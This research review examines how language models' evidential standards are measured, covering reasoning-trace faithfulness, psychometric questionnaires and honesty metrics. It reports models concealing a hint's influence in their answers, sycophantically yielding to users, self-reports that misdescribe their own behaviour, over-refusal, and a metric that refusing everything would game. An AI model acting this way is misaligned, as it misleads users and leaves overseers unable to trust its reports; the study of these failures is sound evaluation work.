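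*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%. Earlier tests by other researchers found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Training method and model family predicted the acknowledgment rate better than model size did.

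The rates depend on how replies are classified. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 replies gave results up to 12.9 points apart, so smaller differences between models mean little. The researcher's choice of hints also affects how candid a model appears. In Young's study, models acknowledged hints that appealed to a user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. He also cites an experiment with logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

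Users often see only the final answer, which discloses less than the reasoning trace. Young's keyword search found signs that the model acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of traces and 28.6% of answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap further. Keywords can't establish suppression, because a trace is usually much longer than an answer and so has more chances to contain a given word. Mentioning a hint also isn't the same as saying that it decided the answer.

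Other researchers test whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the trace to see whether they affect what follows, and concludes that the trace's causal effect depends partly on task difficulty. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) finds that the step from trace to answer is less faithful when the model is less certain of its answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. Faithfulness was not consistently linked to correctness, so a correct answer is not evidence that the stated reasoning produced it.

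Even when a reasoning trace strongly affects a model's answer, it does not fully show what standard the model applies. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave models verified evidence that contradicted their traces. How much a trace contributed to the answer did not indicate whether the model would follow the new evidence. To learn what would change a model's answer, researchers have to test it with contrary evidence.

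### Who should set the standard?

These tests can show which standard a model follows, but not which it should follow. A patient deciding whether to buy zinc may want only claims that large trials support, while a researcher planning a trial may also want the pilot studies, even if some turn out to be false leads.

Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Alignment*, describe such differences with a profile for each user *u*:

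E_u = ⟨r_u, p_u, t_u⟩

Here *r* ranges from 0 (avoid false information, even if that means missing some that is true) to 1 (cover as much as possible). *p* is a ranking of possible responses by how the user wants information presented, and *t* is a list of the aids the user wants, such as citations. The system has its own profile, which is misaligned with the user's when the distance between them exceeds a chosen threshold. The patient's *r* would be close to 0 and the researcher's closer to 1, so no single default would suit both.

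Clark and colleagues studied prompts that people share online to get models to do things like cite reputable sources or express appropriate uncertainty. They also reviewed OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies and products. They found that users could write instructions in plain language but had no adequate way to specify such preferences and no tool to confirm that the system had followed them.

However, users can't reasonably set the whole standard. Clark and colleagues warn that adapting to preferences can turn into sycophancy, where a model accepts a user's false claims to stay agreeable. They also cite evidence that citations increase users' trust even when they are random, so users' satisfaction doesn't prove that the support is good. Professional fields also have rules that a user may not know and that a preference for more sources wouldn't change. A legal expert interviewed for *GroundWork*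 (2026) explained that a ruling's weight depends on the level of the court and how recent the ruling is, and that a Supreme Court decision takes precedence.

A sensible approach would let users choose how much risk of error to accept and how much detail to see, while the relevant field determines what counts as strong evidence. Developers would then have to show that the model's answers follow both the user's choices and the field's standards. To test how a model handles a request for randomised trials only, they could vary the study design and the source's name separately, as Qi and Lerman did, and publish how often each changes the answer.

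## Why do questionnaires written for people fail on models?

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure people's epistemic beliefs. When a model fills one in, its ratings are self-reports, which are useful only if they match what the model does elsewhere. The questionnaire takes the model seconds. Testing what evidence the model requires takes longer, because researchers have to vary the evidence and repeat the question many times.

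No published study appears to have given an epistemic-beliefs questionnaire to models and compared their answers with their behaviour. *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning* (2026) gave a 30-item questionnaire to students who use chatbots, not to the chatbots. The evidence that such questionnaires fail on models comes instead from scales for personality, values, self-efficacy and intellectual humility. Epistemic-beliefs questionnaires have the same format, so they probably fail for the same reasons.

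### The main questionnaires

Marlene Schommer's Epistemological Questionnaire, from 1990, has 63 statements that people rate from 1 to 5. She expected it to measure five dimensions: belief in all-knowing authorities, certain knowledge, simple knowledge, quick learning and fixed ability, but she found only four. Critics also argued that quick learning and fixed ability are beliefs about learning rather than about knowledge. The table shows statements from three later questionnaires, including the Epistemic Belief Inventory, a shorter successor to Schommer's.

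| Questionnaire | Dimension | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Belief Inventory (28 items, rated 1 to 5) | Authority | "People shouldn't question authority" |
| | Simple knowledge | "Too many theories just complicate things" |
| Scale by Conley et al. (26 items, rated 1 to 5) | Source (5 items) | "Whatever the teacher says in science class is true" |
| | Certainty (6) | "All questions in science have one right answer" |
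| | Development (6) | "Ideas in science sometimes change" |
| | Justification (9) | "A good way to know if something is true is to do an experiment" |
| Epistemic and Ontological Cognition Questionnaire (13 items, rated 1 to 6) | Simple and certain knowledge (5) | "What is a fact today will be a fact tomorrow" |
| | Justification by authority (4) | "I believe everything I learn in psychology class" |
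| | Personal justification (4) | "What's a fact depends upon a person's view" |

The 13-item questionnaire lets researchers insert a subject, such as psychology, into its statements. Some newer scales also measure justification by multiple sources, the belief that one should compare several sources before accepting a claim.

Researchers don't agree on what personal justification means. *Formal and Informal Learning and First-Year Psychology Students' Development of Scientific Thinking* (Soyyılmaz, Griffin and colleagues, 2017) describes it as the belief that people must examine information critically before accepting it. *Profiles of epistemological beliefs, knowledge about explanation norms, and explanation skills* (Klopp, Krause-Wichmann and Stark, 2023) describes it as the belief that scientific knowledge is merely scientists' personal opinion. A careful reader would accept the first idea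 and reject the second. The sample statement in the table fits the second better, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone thinks critically.

### Weaknesses in people

Psychologists find the dimensions of a questionnaire by factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike. If the dimensions are real, the same groups should appear in different samples. *Three-factor structure for Epistemic Belief Inventory* (Leal-Soto and Ferrer-Urbina, 2017) lists 30 earlier results for Schommer's questionnaire and its successor. Only eight confirmed the five expected dimensions, and only one of those was for Schommer's original.

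They then gave the successor questionnaire to 1,785 Chilean school students and found that its statements fell into three groups. One group included both "What is true is a matter of opinion" and "Most things worth knowing are easy to understand". It is hard to name a single belief that would lead someone to agree with both.

Reliability is often low too. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the number of statements, *k*, and with their average correlation, *r*. When the statements vary equally, it is

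α = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Researchers usually want a value of at least 0.70. Earlier studies of the Epistemic Belief Inventory reported values from 0.32 to 0.88, and the three Chilean groups of statements had 0.74, 0.63 and 0.49. The group with the odd combination had the lowest value, which for five statements implies an average correlation of only about 0.16. For the 13-item questionnaire, Soyyılmaz and colleagues cite values of a related measure from 0.45 to 0.90, depending on the dimension and context.

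The scale by Conley et al. has done better. *Psychometric Validation of the Scientific Epistemic Beliefs Questionnaire Among Mexican University Students* (Azuela, Ramírez-Hernández et al., 2026) tested it on 791 students and found its four dimensions after dropping four statements. The overall alpha was 0.85, but Leal-Soto and Ferrer-Urbina point out that an overall alpha can't be interpreted when a questionnaire measures several dimensions.

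Schiefer, Edelsbrunner and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Beliefs in Science*, mention further criticisms of such questionnaires, including that it isn't always clear what people are thinking of when they answer. But students with more sophisticated beliefs tend to do better at school, so the scores do carry information about students.

### What a rating assumes

Suppose a student rates the statement "Scientific knowledge is always true" a 4. A psychologist who treats this as a measurement of the student's beliefs assumes that the student has a lasting belief on the subject and would answer much the same next week. The psychologist also assumes that the student read the statement as its writers meant it and gave her own view instead of the answer she thought the psychologist wanted. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) likewise notes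 that self-reports are useful only if people can describe their own tendencies accurately and aren't too concerned with how they appear.

The psychologist also assumes that the students' ratings will differ, because factor analysis and alpha both use differences between people. If everyone gave the same ratings, no statement would correlate with any other, and the psychologist couldn't find any dimensions.

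People meet these assumptions only partly. Models may not meet them at all, and researchers can test each one.

### Reversed statements

A respondent who understands a statement should give the opposite answer to its negation. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying AI Psychology*, tested this on self-efficacy, which in people means confidence in their ability to succeed. They wrote six statements about requests that are difficult or impossible for language models, such as retrieving real-time data, and had each model rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A second version of each statement replaced "can" with "cannot". A model that gives 80 to both versions contradicts itself, because 80 for "cannot" implies 20 for "can".

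For several of the nine models, including ChatGPT and Mistral-7B, the ratings on the two versions matched little better than chance, so these models' scores depended on which version the researchers used. Six pairs of ratings is a small sample, and newer models may handle "cannot" better.

Li and colleagues also sent the models more than 900 requests of the same six types. Mixtral 8x7B had reported no confidence in processing sensory and other non-text data, yet it answered over half of the requests involving such data without mentioning any limitation. GPT-4's confidence ratings generally matched its replies.

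*Can a Hallucinating Model help in Reducing Human "Hallucination"?* (2024) tested language models on 36 statements about superstitions, religion and conspiracy theories. In the published table, GPT-4 gave 34 of them the top rating, "strongly agree". These included "It is possible to contact the dead with the help of a medium" and "It is impossible for a dead relative to communicate with us". The study concludes that the models did better than the average person, which can't be right if those ratings mean agreement. GPT-4 may have used the scale for something else, such as how sure it was of its own verdict. When the researchers negated the statements, the three models they tested didn't consistently reverse their answers.

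The scale by Conley et al. has little protection against a habit of agreeing. Its statements about source and certainty all describe scientific knowledge as fixed or handed down by authorities, while those about development and justification all describe science as open to change, testing or new ideas. A model that gave every statement a 5 would seem to trust authority and believe in fixed answers while valuing experiments and expecting science to change. A psychologist might take this for an unusual mixture of beliefs. The altruism scale in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) includes reversed statements to detect such a habit, but they help only if the model interprets the reversed wording correctly.

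### Order and wording

Some models also favour an answer because of its position in the list. In Li and colleagues' tests, position had little effect on GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B but more on ChatGPT and Llama 3 8B. Researchers can ask each question twice, once with the scale running from low to high and once with it reversed, and average the ratings. This cancels the bias but may leave a meaningless score. On a six-point scale, a model that always chose the last option would score 6 and then 1, and its average of 3.5 would look like a moderate opinion.

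Most of the models gave consistent answers when Li and colleagues replaced a noun in a question, but often gave inconsistent ones when the researchers changed the question's logic.

The order of the statements could matter as well. If a researcher puts the whole questionnaire in one conversation, the model's earlier ratings become part of the text it continues, and its later ratings may agree with them for that reason alone. Asking each question in a new conversation prevents this.

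### Questionnaires compared with everyday replies

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared questionnaire scores with the replies models are likely to give to ordinary questions. They tested eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families, with 4 to 235 billion parameters. One pair of questionnaires, a long and a short one, measures ten values, such as benevolence and power. Another pair measures five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

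The everyday replies came from an existing collection of 104 questions that people had asked chatbots, advice columnists or other internet users, with five possible replies to each question. In an earlier study, 681 people rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking and filled in the short questionnaires. A reply counts as expressing a trait if its ratings correlated at 0.30 or higher with people's scores for that trait.

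Song and colleagues then computed how likely each model was to write each reply. The probability of a reply is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

ln P(reply) = ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + …

A trait's score is the average of these logarithms over the replies that express it. The researchers average within each question first, so every question counts equally. Longer replies tend to get lower scores because every extra token adds a negative number, but the main result also held when the researchers divided by the number of tokens.

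For each model, they ranked the values and traits by score and compared the rankings. The table shows the average correlations over the eight models.

| Comparison | Values | Personality traits |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Reply probabilities and long questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Reply probabilities and short questionnaire | 0.28 | 0.11 |

For models, the two questionnaires agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the reply probabilities. People's questionnaire scores predicted which replies they identified with, even among participants whose data the researchers had not used to link replies to traits. So the mismatch in models isn't simply due to the questionnaires and the replies being about different things.

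The averages don't show how much the models differed. For Qwen2.5 72B, all four correlations between questionnaires and reply probabilities were between 0.64 and 0.90. For Gemma 3 27B, the two for personality were −0.50 and −0.80. With only five traits to rank, swapping two of them can change a correlation a lot, so the figures for single models are uncertain. But a user with only the questionnaire scores couldn't tell whether they came from a model like Qwen or one like Gemma.

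Random error in the reply scores could also lower the agreement, though another result suggests that the scores aren't just noise. When Song and colleagues compared models before and after instruction tuning, the ten value scores changed in a similar pattern in all four pairs of models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78.

The method measures how likely a model is to write replies that someone else composed, and those replies may differ from what the model writes freely. It also requires token probabilities, so the study doesn't cover closed commercial models.

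### Statements with an obvious purpose

If a model has a lasting tendency to be agreeable, it should show up across statements and situations. Song and colleagues measured how much of the variation in a model's scores depends on which value or trait an item measures:

η² = variation between traits ÷ total variation

On the long questionnaires, η² averaged 0.53 for values and 0.49 for personality, compared with 0.23 and 0.09 for randomly shuffled labels. On the everyday replies, it was no higher than chance. Part of this difference comes from the replies themselves, since people's ratings of them gave an η² of only 0.084 for values, though that was clearly above the chance level of 0.023.

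One explanation is that models recognise what a statement measures. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is plainly about agreeableness. In the collection of replies, one item on agreeableness is a dilemma about whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend. The researchers showed seven of the models each item with a definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of true matches a model found with the share of its claimed matches that were true. Average F1 was between 0.69 and 0.83 on the four questionnaires and 0.09, near chance, on the replies.

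To test this explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 statements in the long questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for example, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". For personality, η² fell from 0.49 to 0.24, with a drop in all eight models. For values, it fell from 0.53 to 0.43, which could be due to chance. The rewriting also hid the purpose of the values statements less well, since F1 fell only from 0.70 to 0.63.

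The new statements are also more specific, and people may answer specific statements less consistently too. Giving people the rewritten questionnaires would show how much of the drop in consistency is unique to models.

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect of obvious wording. Across the four pairs of models, tuning raised the average η² for the original value statements from 0.42 to 0.61 but left it at 0.45 for the rewritten ones. Tuning also changed how the models described themselves more consistently than it changed which replies they were likely to give. Questionnaire scores for socially desirable values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while the corresponding reply scores rose in seven and fell in five.

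Models may also remember the questionnaires from training. For instance, Azuela and colleagues print all 26 statements of the scale by Conley et al., under the names of their dimensions, in an article anyone can read online. The rewritten statements don't separate memory from recognition, because new wording makes both harder.

Another problem with epistemic-beliefs questionnaires is that a model can answer them as it would trivia questions. For example, "New discoveries can change what scientists think is true" is a fact about science. A high score would show that the model has learned what educators regard as a sophisticated view, but not whether it asks for good evidence before it accepts a claim. The statements on development and justification are also too easy to separate people with advanced views. Azuela and colleagues found that both dimensions gave most of their information about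 students with low to moderate scores. Models that all agree with these statements would get nearly the same score, however differently they treat evidence.

### Personas in place of a population

Factor analysis needs differences between people, which a single model doesn't provide. Researchers can create this variation by telling the model to answer as various people, such as an elderly woman or a right-wing voter, but its ratings may then reflect what it has learned about those groups.

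Song and colleagues gave seven models eight such personas and recorded how each changed the ten value scores. They compared the changes with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. In the table, 1 means the changes followed the same pattern as those differences, and −1 means they followed the opposite pattern.

| Persona | Long values questionnaire | Reply probabilities |
|---|---|---|
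| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.03 |

The personas' questionnaire answers mostly followed the human pattern, but the changes were more than three times as large as the differences between real groups. The reply probabilities also changed, but they didn't follow the human pattern.

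For sex, politics and education, the reply figures for opposite groups are almost mirror images. This would happen if every persona changed the probabilities in roughly the same way. Men's values differ from the average in the opposite direction to women's, so a change that resembles one group will look like the reverse of the other. Song and colleagues don't test this explanation.

In either case, factors found in a population of personas would describe how a model portrays people in questionnaires, not the model's own standards or even how it replies when it adopts the personas.

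### The case for validity

Greg Serapio-García and colleagues make the best-developed case for giving such questionnaires to models in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). Human language carries a great deal of information about personality, and models learn from that language and produce more of it. A questionnaire might therefore measure regularities in a model's output, whether or not the model has a mind. They don't take this for granted, and propose tests that a questionnaire should pass:

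- Reliability: statements about the same trait get consistent ratings.
- Convergent validity: the scores agree with another measure of the same trait.
- Discriminant validity: the scores agree less with measures of other traits.
- Criterion validity: the scores are related to the behaviour that the trait should predict.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found some support for stable traits by comparing six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. After tuning, ratings on a personality questionnaire varied about 40% less across repeated runs and prompts. Models' scores for self-regulation also rose with conscientiousness and fell with neuroticism, as they do in people.

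However, a model could pass the first three tests merely by recognising what each statement measures. It would then rate similar statements alike, give consistent ratings across questionnaires and keep the traits apart. Song and colleagues' scores were poor predictors of likely replies, even though their long and short questionnaires correlated at 0.74 and 0.77, which looks like good convergent validity. Criterion validity is the test that matters, because it requires the scores to predict something other than more ratings.

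Han and colleagues ran such a test on 12 instruction-tuned models. The tasks included a card game that measures risk-taking, moral dilemmas where a user disagrees with the model, and factual questions that measure calibration. About 24% of the relationships between traits and tasks were statistically significant, more than the 5% or so expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant relationships had the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no detectable effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

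Han and colleagues' test doesn't settle whether the questionnaires are valid, because they analysed each model separately. They tested whether a model behaved more agreeably in the runs where it described itself as more agreeable. Personality questionnaires are mainly meant to show differences between people, so the equivalent test would compare behaviour across many models with different scores.

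The largest models also did somewhat better. The relationships ran in the same direction as in people 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3's 95% interval excluded 50%. If all 12 models performed at chance and their results were independent, there would still be about a 46% probability that at least one interval excluded 50%. This is therefore weak evidence that questionnaires work better on larger models.

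A questionnaire might therefore still be valid for a particular model and purpose. But before relying on it, someone would have to show that its scores predict the model's behaviour, which requires the behavioural tests that the questionnaire was meant to replace. Questionnaires written for models need the same check, since *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that self-reports differed from people's ratings for most models.

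### Intellectual humility and actual decisions

Intellectual humility is the willingness to recognise that one's beliefs may be wrong and to reconsider them. It is close to the usual epistemic beliefs, though not one of them, and researchers have compared models' scores for it with the models' decisions. It is easy to guess the desirable answer to a typical questionnaire statement, such as "I welcome different ways of thinking about important topics", quoted in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse* (2026).

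Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave a nine-statement humility scale to 35 physicians and psychologists and to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders*). The models averaged 41.4 out of 45 and the experts 29.0. They suggest that in models, such scales probably measure sycophancy and training to appear modest rather than real caution.

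They also had the models and experts assess fictional people with conditions such as autism, ADHD or dyslexia, rating how well each person functioned and deciding whether the person needed long-term care. Neither group's ratings were significantly related to its decisions, although one would expect more decisions in favour of care where the ratings were low. Higher humility scores weren't associated with more consistent decisions in either group.

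For the models, this is weak evidence that humility scores and consistency are unrelated. Their scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, which left little variation to relate to anything. The researchers also ran each model three times and counted the results as 21 respondents, although runs of the same model aren't independent. If scores from the same model had a correlation of 0.9, three runs would carry as much information as 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.07 independent runs, and all 21 would carry as much as about 7.5. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* avoids this problem by averaging the repeated runs of each of its 24 models before the analysis.

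Consistency isn't a close match for humility either, since someone can be open to correction and still make inconsistent decisions. A more direct test would be to give a model strong and then weak evidence against its decision, and see whether it changes its mind only for the strong evidence. Another is to check whether a model admits doubt when it is wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was among the seven models that rated themselves so humble, but in Sun and colleagues' web-search experiment, the agent running on that model never mentioned uncertainty when it was wrong.

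## What can replace a questionnaire?

The obvious replacement is a questionnaire written for language models. Statements about forgiveness or talkativeness describe people, so when a model's ratings of them don't match its behaviour, the problem may be the statements. Statements about things models do might work better.

### Statements about what models do

Juan Manuel Contreras tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. He wrote 300 items on habits that vary between models, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests and hedging. In 240 of them, the model rates a statement about itself from 1 to 5, for example "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for". The other 60 describe a situation and offer four possible responses. The models answered every item 30 times, each in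 a new conversation.

Factor analysis sorted 100 of the 240 statements into five traits. Confidence and hedging were among the 12 topics that Contreras started from, but neither formed a trait of its own.

To measure behaviour, he gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each. Then 151 people rated 300 of the 2,500 replies for the five traits. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each also rated all the replies except those from its own developer's models. The last three columns give correlations across the 25 models.

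| Trait | Cronbach's alpha | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | 0.97 | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (refuses, takes care) | 0.94 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.93 | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds disclaimers and offers) | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
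| Mean | | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and people's ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Self-report failed most clearly on guardedness, because people's ratings were most reliable for that trait. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

After correcting for random error in the scores, four of the five correlations are still between −0.18 and 0.26. The correlation for verbosity rises to 0.71, but its uncorrected interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70, so that link is uncertain. The models may also have had too few chances to show some traits in the 20 requests.

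The high alphas didn't help, because alpha compares the statements only with each other. A model that always describes itself as cautious will get a consistent score for caution, however it behaves. Contreras also kept only statements that varied together across these 25 models, which raises alpha. He got nearly the same values from a second set of runs, but those came from the same models, whose scores hardly changed. When he changed the format to 60 situations covering the same 12 topics, the models ranked in an unrelated order, with an average correlation of −0.07.

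### Why agreement with model judges is weak evidence

Checking a questionnaire only against model judges, which are cheaper than people, would have been misleading for responsiveness. Self-report had a correlation of 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings.

The judges and the models that describe themselves may have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant is like. If so, they can agree with each other without agreeing with people, and adding judges won't remove an error that all of them make. The length and formatting of the replies didn't explain the agreement in this case.

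The evidence for such a shared error is suggestive at best. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 was barely significant (p = 0.04), with no correction for testing several traits. Contreras also calculated that if a single quality lay behind all three sets of scores, the correlation between self-report and people's ratings would be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31, even with noisy ratings. The actual figure is lower, but with only 25 models the difference could be due to chance.

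### Specific statements and separate conversations

Even in people, broad personality traits only weakly predict what someone does in a particular situation, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. The Theory of Planned Behavior, from social psychology, concerns a person's intention to do one particular thing, which correlates with behaviour at about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on 11 models. For example, one personality statement is "I see myself as someone who is cautious", and the corresponding intention statement is "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully".

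The researchers used four tasks:

- In the card game, the model decides how many cards to turn over, at the risk of a penalty.
- In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma, sees someone disagree and answers again.
- In the honesty task, it states its confidence in a factual answer and then reviews it.
- In the stereotyping task, it sorts words in a text version of a test for implicit bias.

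For each task, the models rated statements about two contrasting policies, such as judging independently and deferring when unsure. The researchers then measured how closely the models' behaviour followed each policy. The task came either in the same conversation as the ratings or in a new one. The table gives the correlations between specific statements and behaviour. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

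| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Match between the two settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Stereotyping | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The personality statements predicted almost nothing in either setting, with correlations of 0.07 at most.

A correlation between a model's ratings and its behaviour in the same conversation can't show that the model has a lasting disposition, because the model may only be staying consistent with its earlier ratings. This effect can be large for sycophancy. After rating statements about independent judgement, the models almost never gave in to the other person, but several of them gave in 75% to 100% of the time in separate conversations. Answering the questionnaire had changed the behaviour it was supposed to predict, so a safety test run this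 way would have made these models look much less sycophantic than they are.

The honesty result looks more like a disposition, because most of the correlation remained in separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues call it provisional because the two honesty policies aren't opposites, which ruled out one of their checks. Models also varied widely around the average. Across all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, while Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

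Each figure combines ratings of two policies, so models that endorse unbiased sorting and then sort by stereotype will produce a negative number. This may explain the negative correlation for stereotyping, which doesn't necessarily mean that a model becomes more biased when it states a stronger intention to be fair.

The researchers also told the models to answer as 30 different characters, to see whether a stable identity would make their self-reports match their behaviour. The self-reports generally became more consistent from one conversation to the next, but no model that had lost the correlation between self-reports and behaviour regained it.

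### Ratings of a single answer

A self-report can be more specific still, covering only the answer a model has just given. Stated confidence is the usual example, but models can be asked other questions too. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models work on 38 tasks, ranging from coding to moral judgement. After each answer, the model rated its effort, understanding, ability, pleasantness, self-esteem and the task's relevance to its goals from 1 to 10, and then its confidence.

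Ratings of effort and ability were usually the best predictors of whether an answer was wrong, and answers rated as high effort were more likely to be wrong. Using the best of the seven ratings instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. This comparison favors the ratings, because the researchers picked the best one for each model from the same answers on which they report the gain. The ratings of pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

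Ratings of effort worked best for problems that need reasoning, while ratings of ability and confidence worked better for recalling facts. This makes sense because a model can fail to recall a name even when the question seems to need little work.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues also describe effort as better calibrated than confidence. That claim is harder to accept, because an effort rating of 3 is not a probability of being right. They had to convert the ratings into stand-ins for probabilities before comparing them with accuracy.

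In a further test, models could decline hard questions after reflecting on their likely effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28.2% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, 32.2% of its answers were right, rising to 35.2% if it first reflected on its confidence and 39.4% if it first reflected on effort. Other models gained much less. Gemini 3 Flash declined few of the questions it would have got wrong, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse after reflecting on effort than when it could simply decline.

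These effort ratings may come from recognising which questions are hard rather than from any view of the model's own processing. They still helped to predict errors after the researchers controlled for outside ratings of difficulty, which suggests that they carry some information about how well a particular model handles a particular task. A user who only wants to know which answers to check doesn't need to know where the ratings come from. But the ratings can't show what evidence the model requires before it accepts a claim.

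### The Epistemic Honesty Quotient

Another approach is to score what models do when they shouldn't know the answer, instead of asking them about themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) wrote 3,000 such questions about invented people and things, events after the model's training data ends, obscure facts, and documents from which the researchers had deleted the answer.

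A program labels each reply as declining to answer, hedging, or giving an unqualified answer that is right or wrong. The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ) combines three scores:

- Restraint (EHQ₁) is the share of replies that decline or hedge.
- Avoiding falsehoods (EHQ₂) is 1 minus the share of unqualified wrong answers.
- Calibration (EHQ₃) is 1 minus the expected calibration error of the unqualified answers.

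EHQ = 0.30 × EHQ₁ + 0.45 × EHQ₂ + 0.25 × EHQ₃

The measure is only partly behavioural, because the calibration score uses the model's stated confidence. The results for 14 models ranged from 0.31 to 0.81. The table shows five of these results, including the highest and lowest.

| Model | Restraint | Avoiding falsehoods | Calibration | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
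| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The combined score hides differences that matter to users. The two Claude models have almost the same score, but when they answer, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence is a much better guide to whether the answer is right. GPT-5.4 mini scores lower than Gemma 4 31B even though its confidence is far better calibrated. The ranking depends partly on the weights, which reflect the researchers' view of how harmful each failure is.

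The scores for restraint and avoiding falsehoods also overlap, with a correlation of 0.99 across the models. They differ only by the share of unqualified right answers, which is zero by design for half the questions. Three quarters of the weight therefore goes to scores that measure nearly the same thing. A model could exploit this by refusing almost everything. If it declined 2,999 questions and answered the last one wrongly with 100% confidence, its EHQ would be 0.75, higher than the scores of ten of the 14 models.

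The program's labels are another weakness. Two people who independently labelled 560 replies agreed closely, scoring 0.91 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the program scored only 0.41 against the final human labels. It missed some of the models' restraint, and seems to have missed more for other models than for Claude models. The four Claude models still ranked highest with the human labels, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than the exact scores.

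Şenol and colleagues checked for needless refusal on one type of question. They put the deleted answers back into the documents and asked again. In 95.8% of the pairs, the model declined or hedged when the answer was missing and gave it correctly when it was there. A model that refused everything would have failed this check. They ran no matching check on the other three types, so refusals there may reflect general caution rather than recognition of a gap.

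### Turning a questionnaire item into a test

The same kind of matched comparison can replace an item about epistemic beliefs. "I believe everything I learn in psychology class" is meant to measure justification by authority. A model doesn't attend classes, but a researcher can test whether attributing a claim to a psychology class makes the model more likely to accept it when the evidence is the same. One hypothesis is that, when the evidence contradicts a claim, the model will accept it more often from a psychology lecturer than from a stranger online. The researcher should set a minimum difference in advance, say 10 percentage points, so that a trivial effect doesn't count as support.

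The researcher writes 200 claims about invented findings, such as "People score higher on the Tarrant memory test in the morning than in the evening". If the findings were real, the model could answer from memory and ignore the prompt. Half the claims should run in the opposite direction (evening above morning), so that the results don't depend on which direction sounds more plausible.

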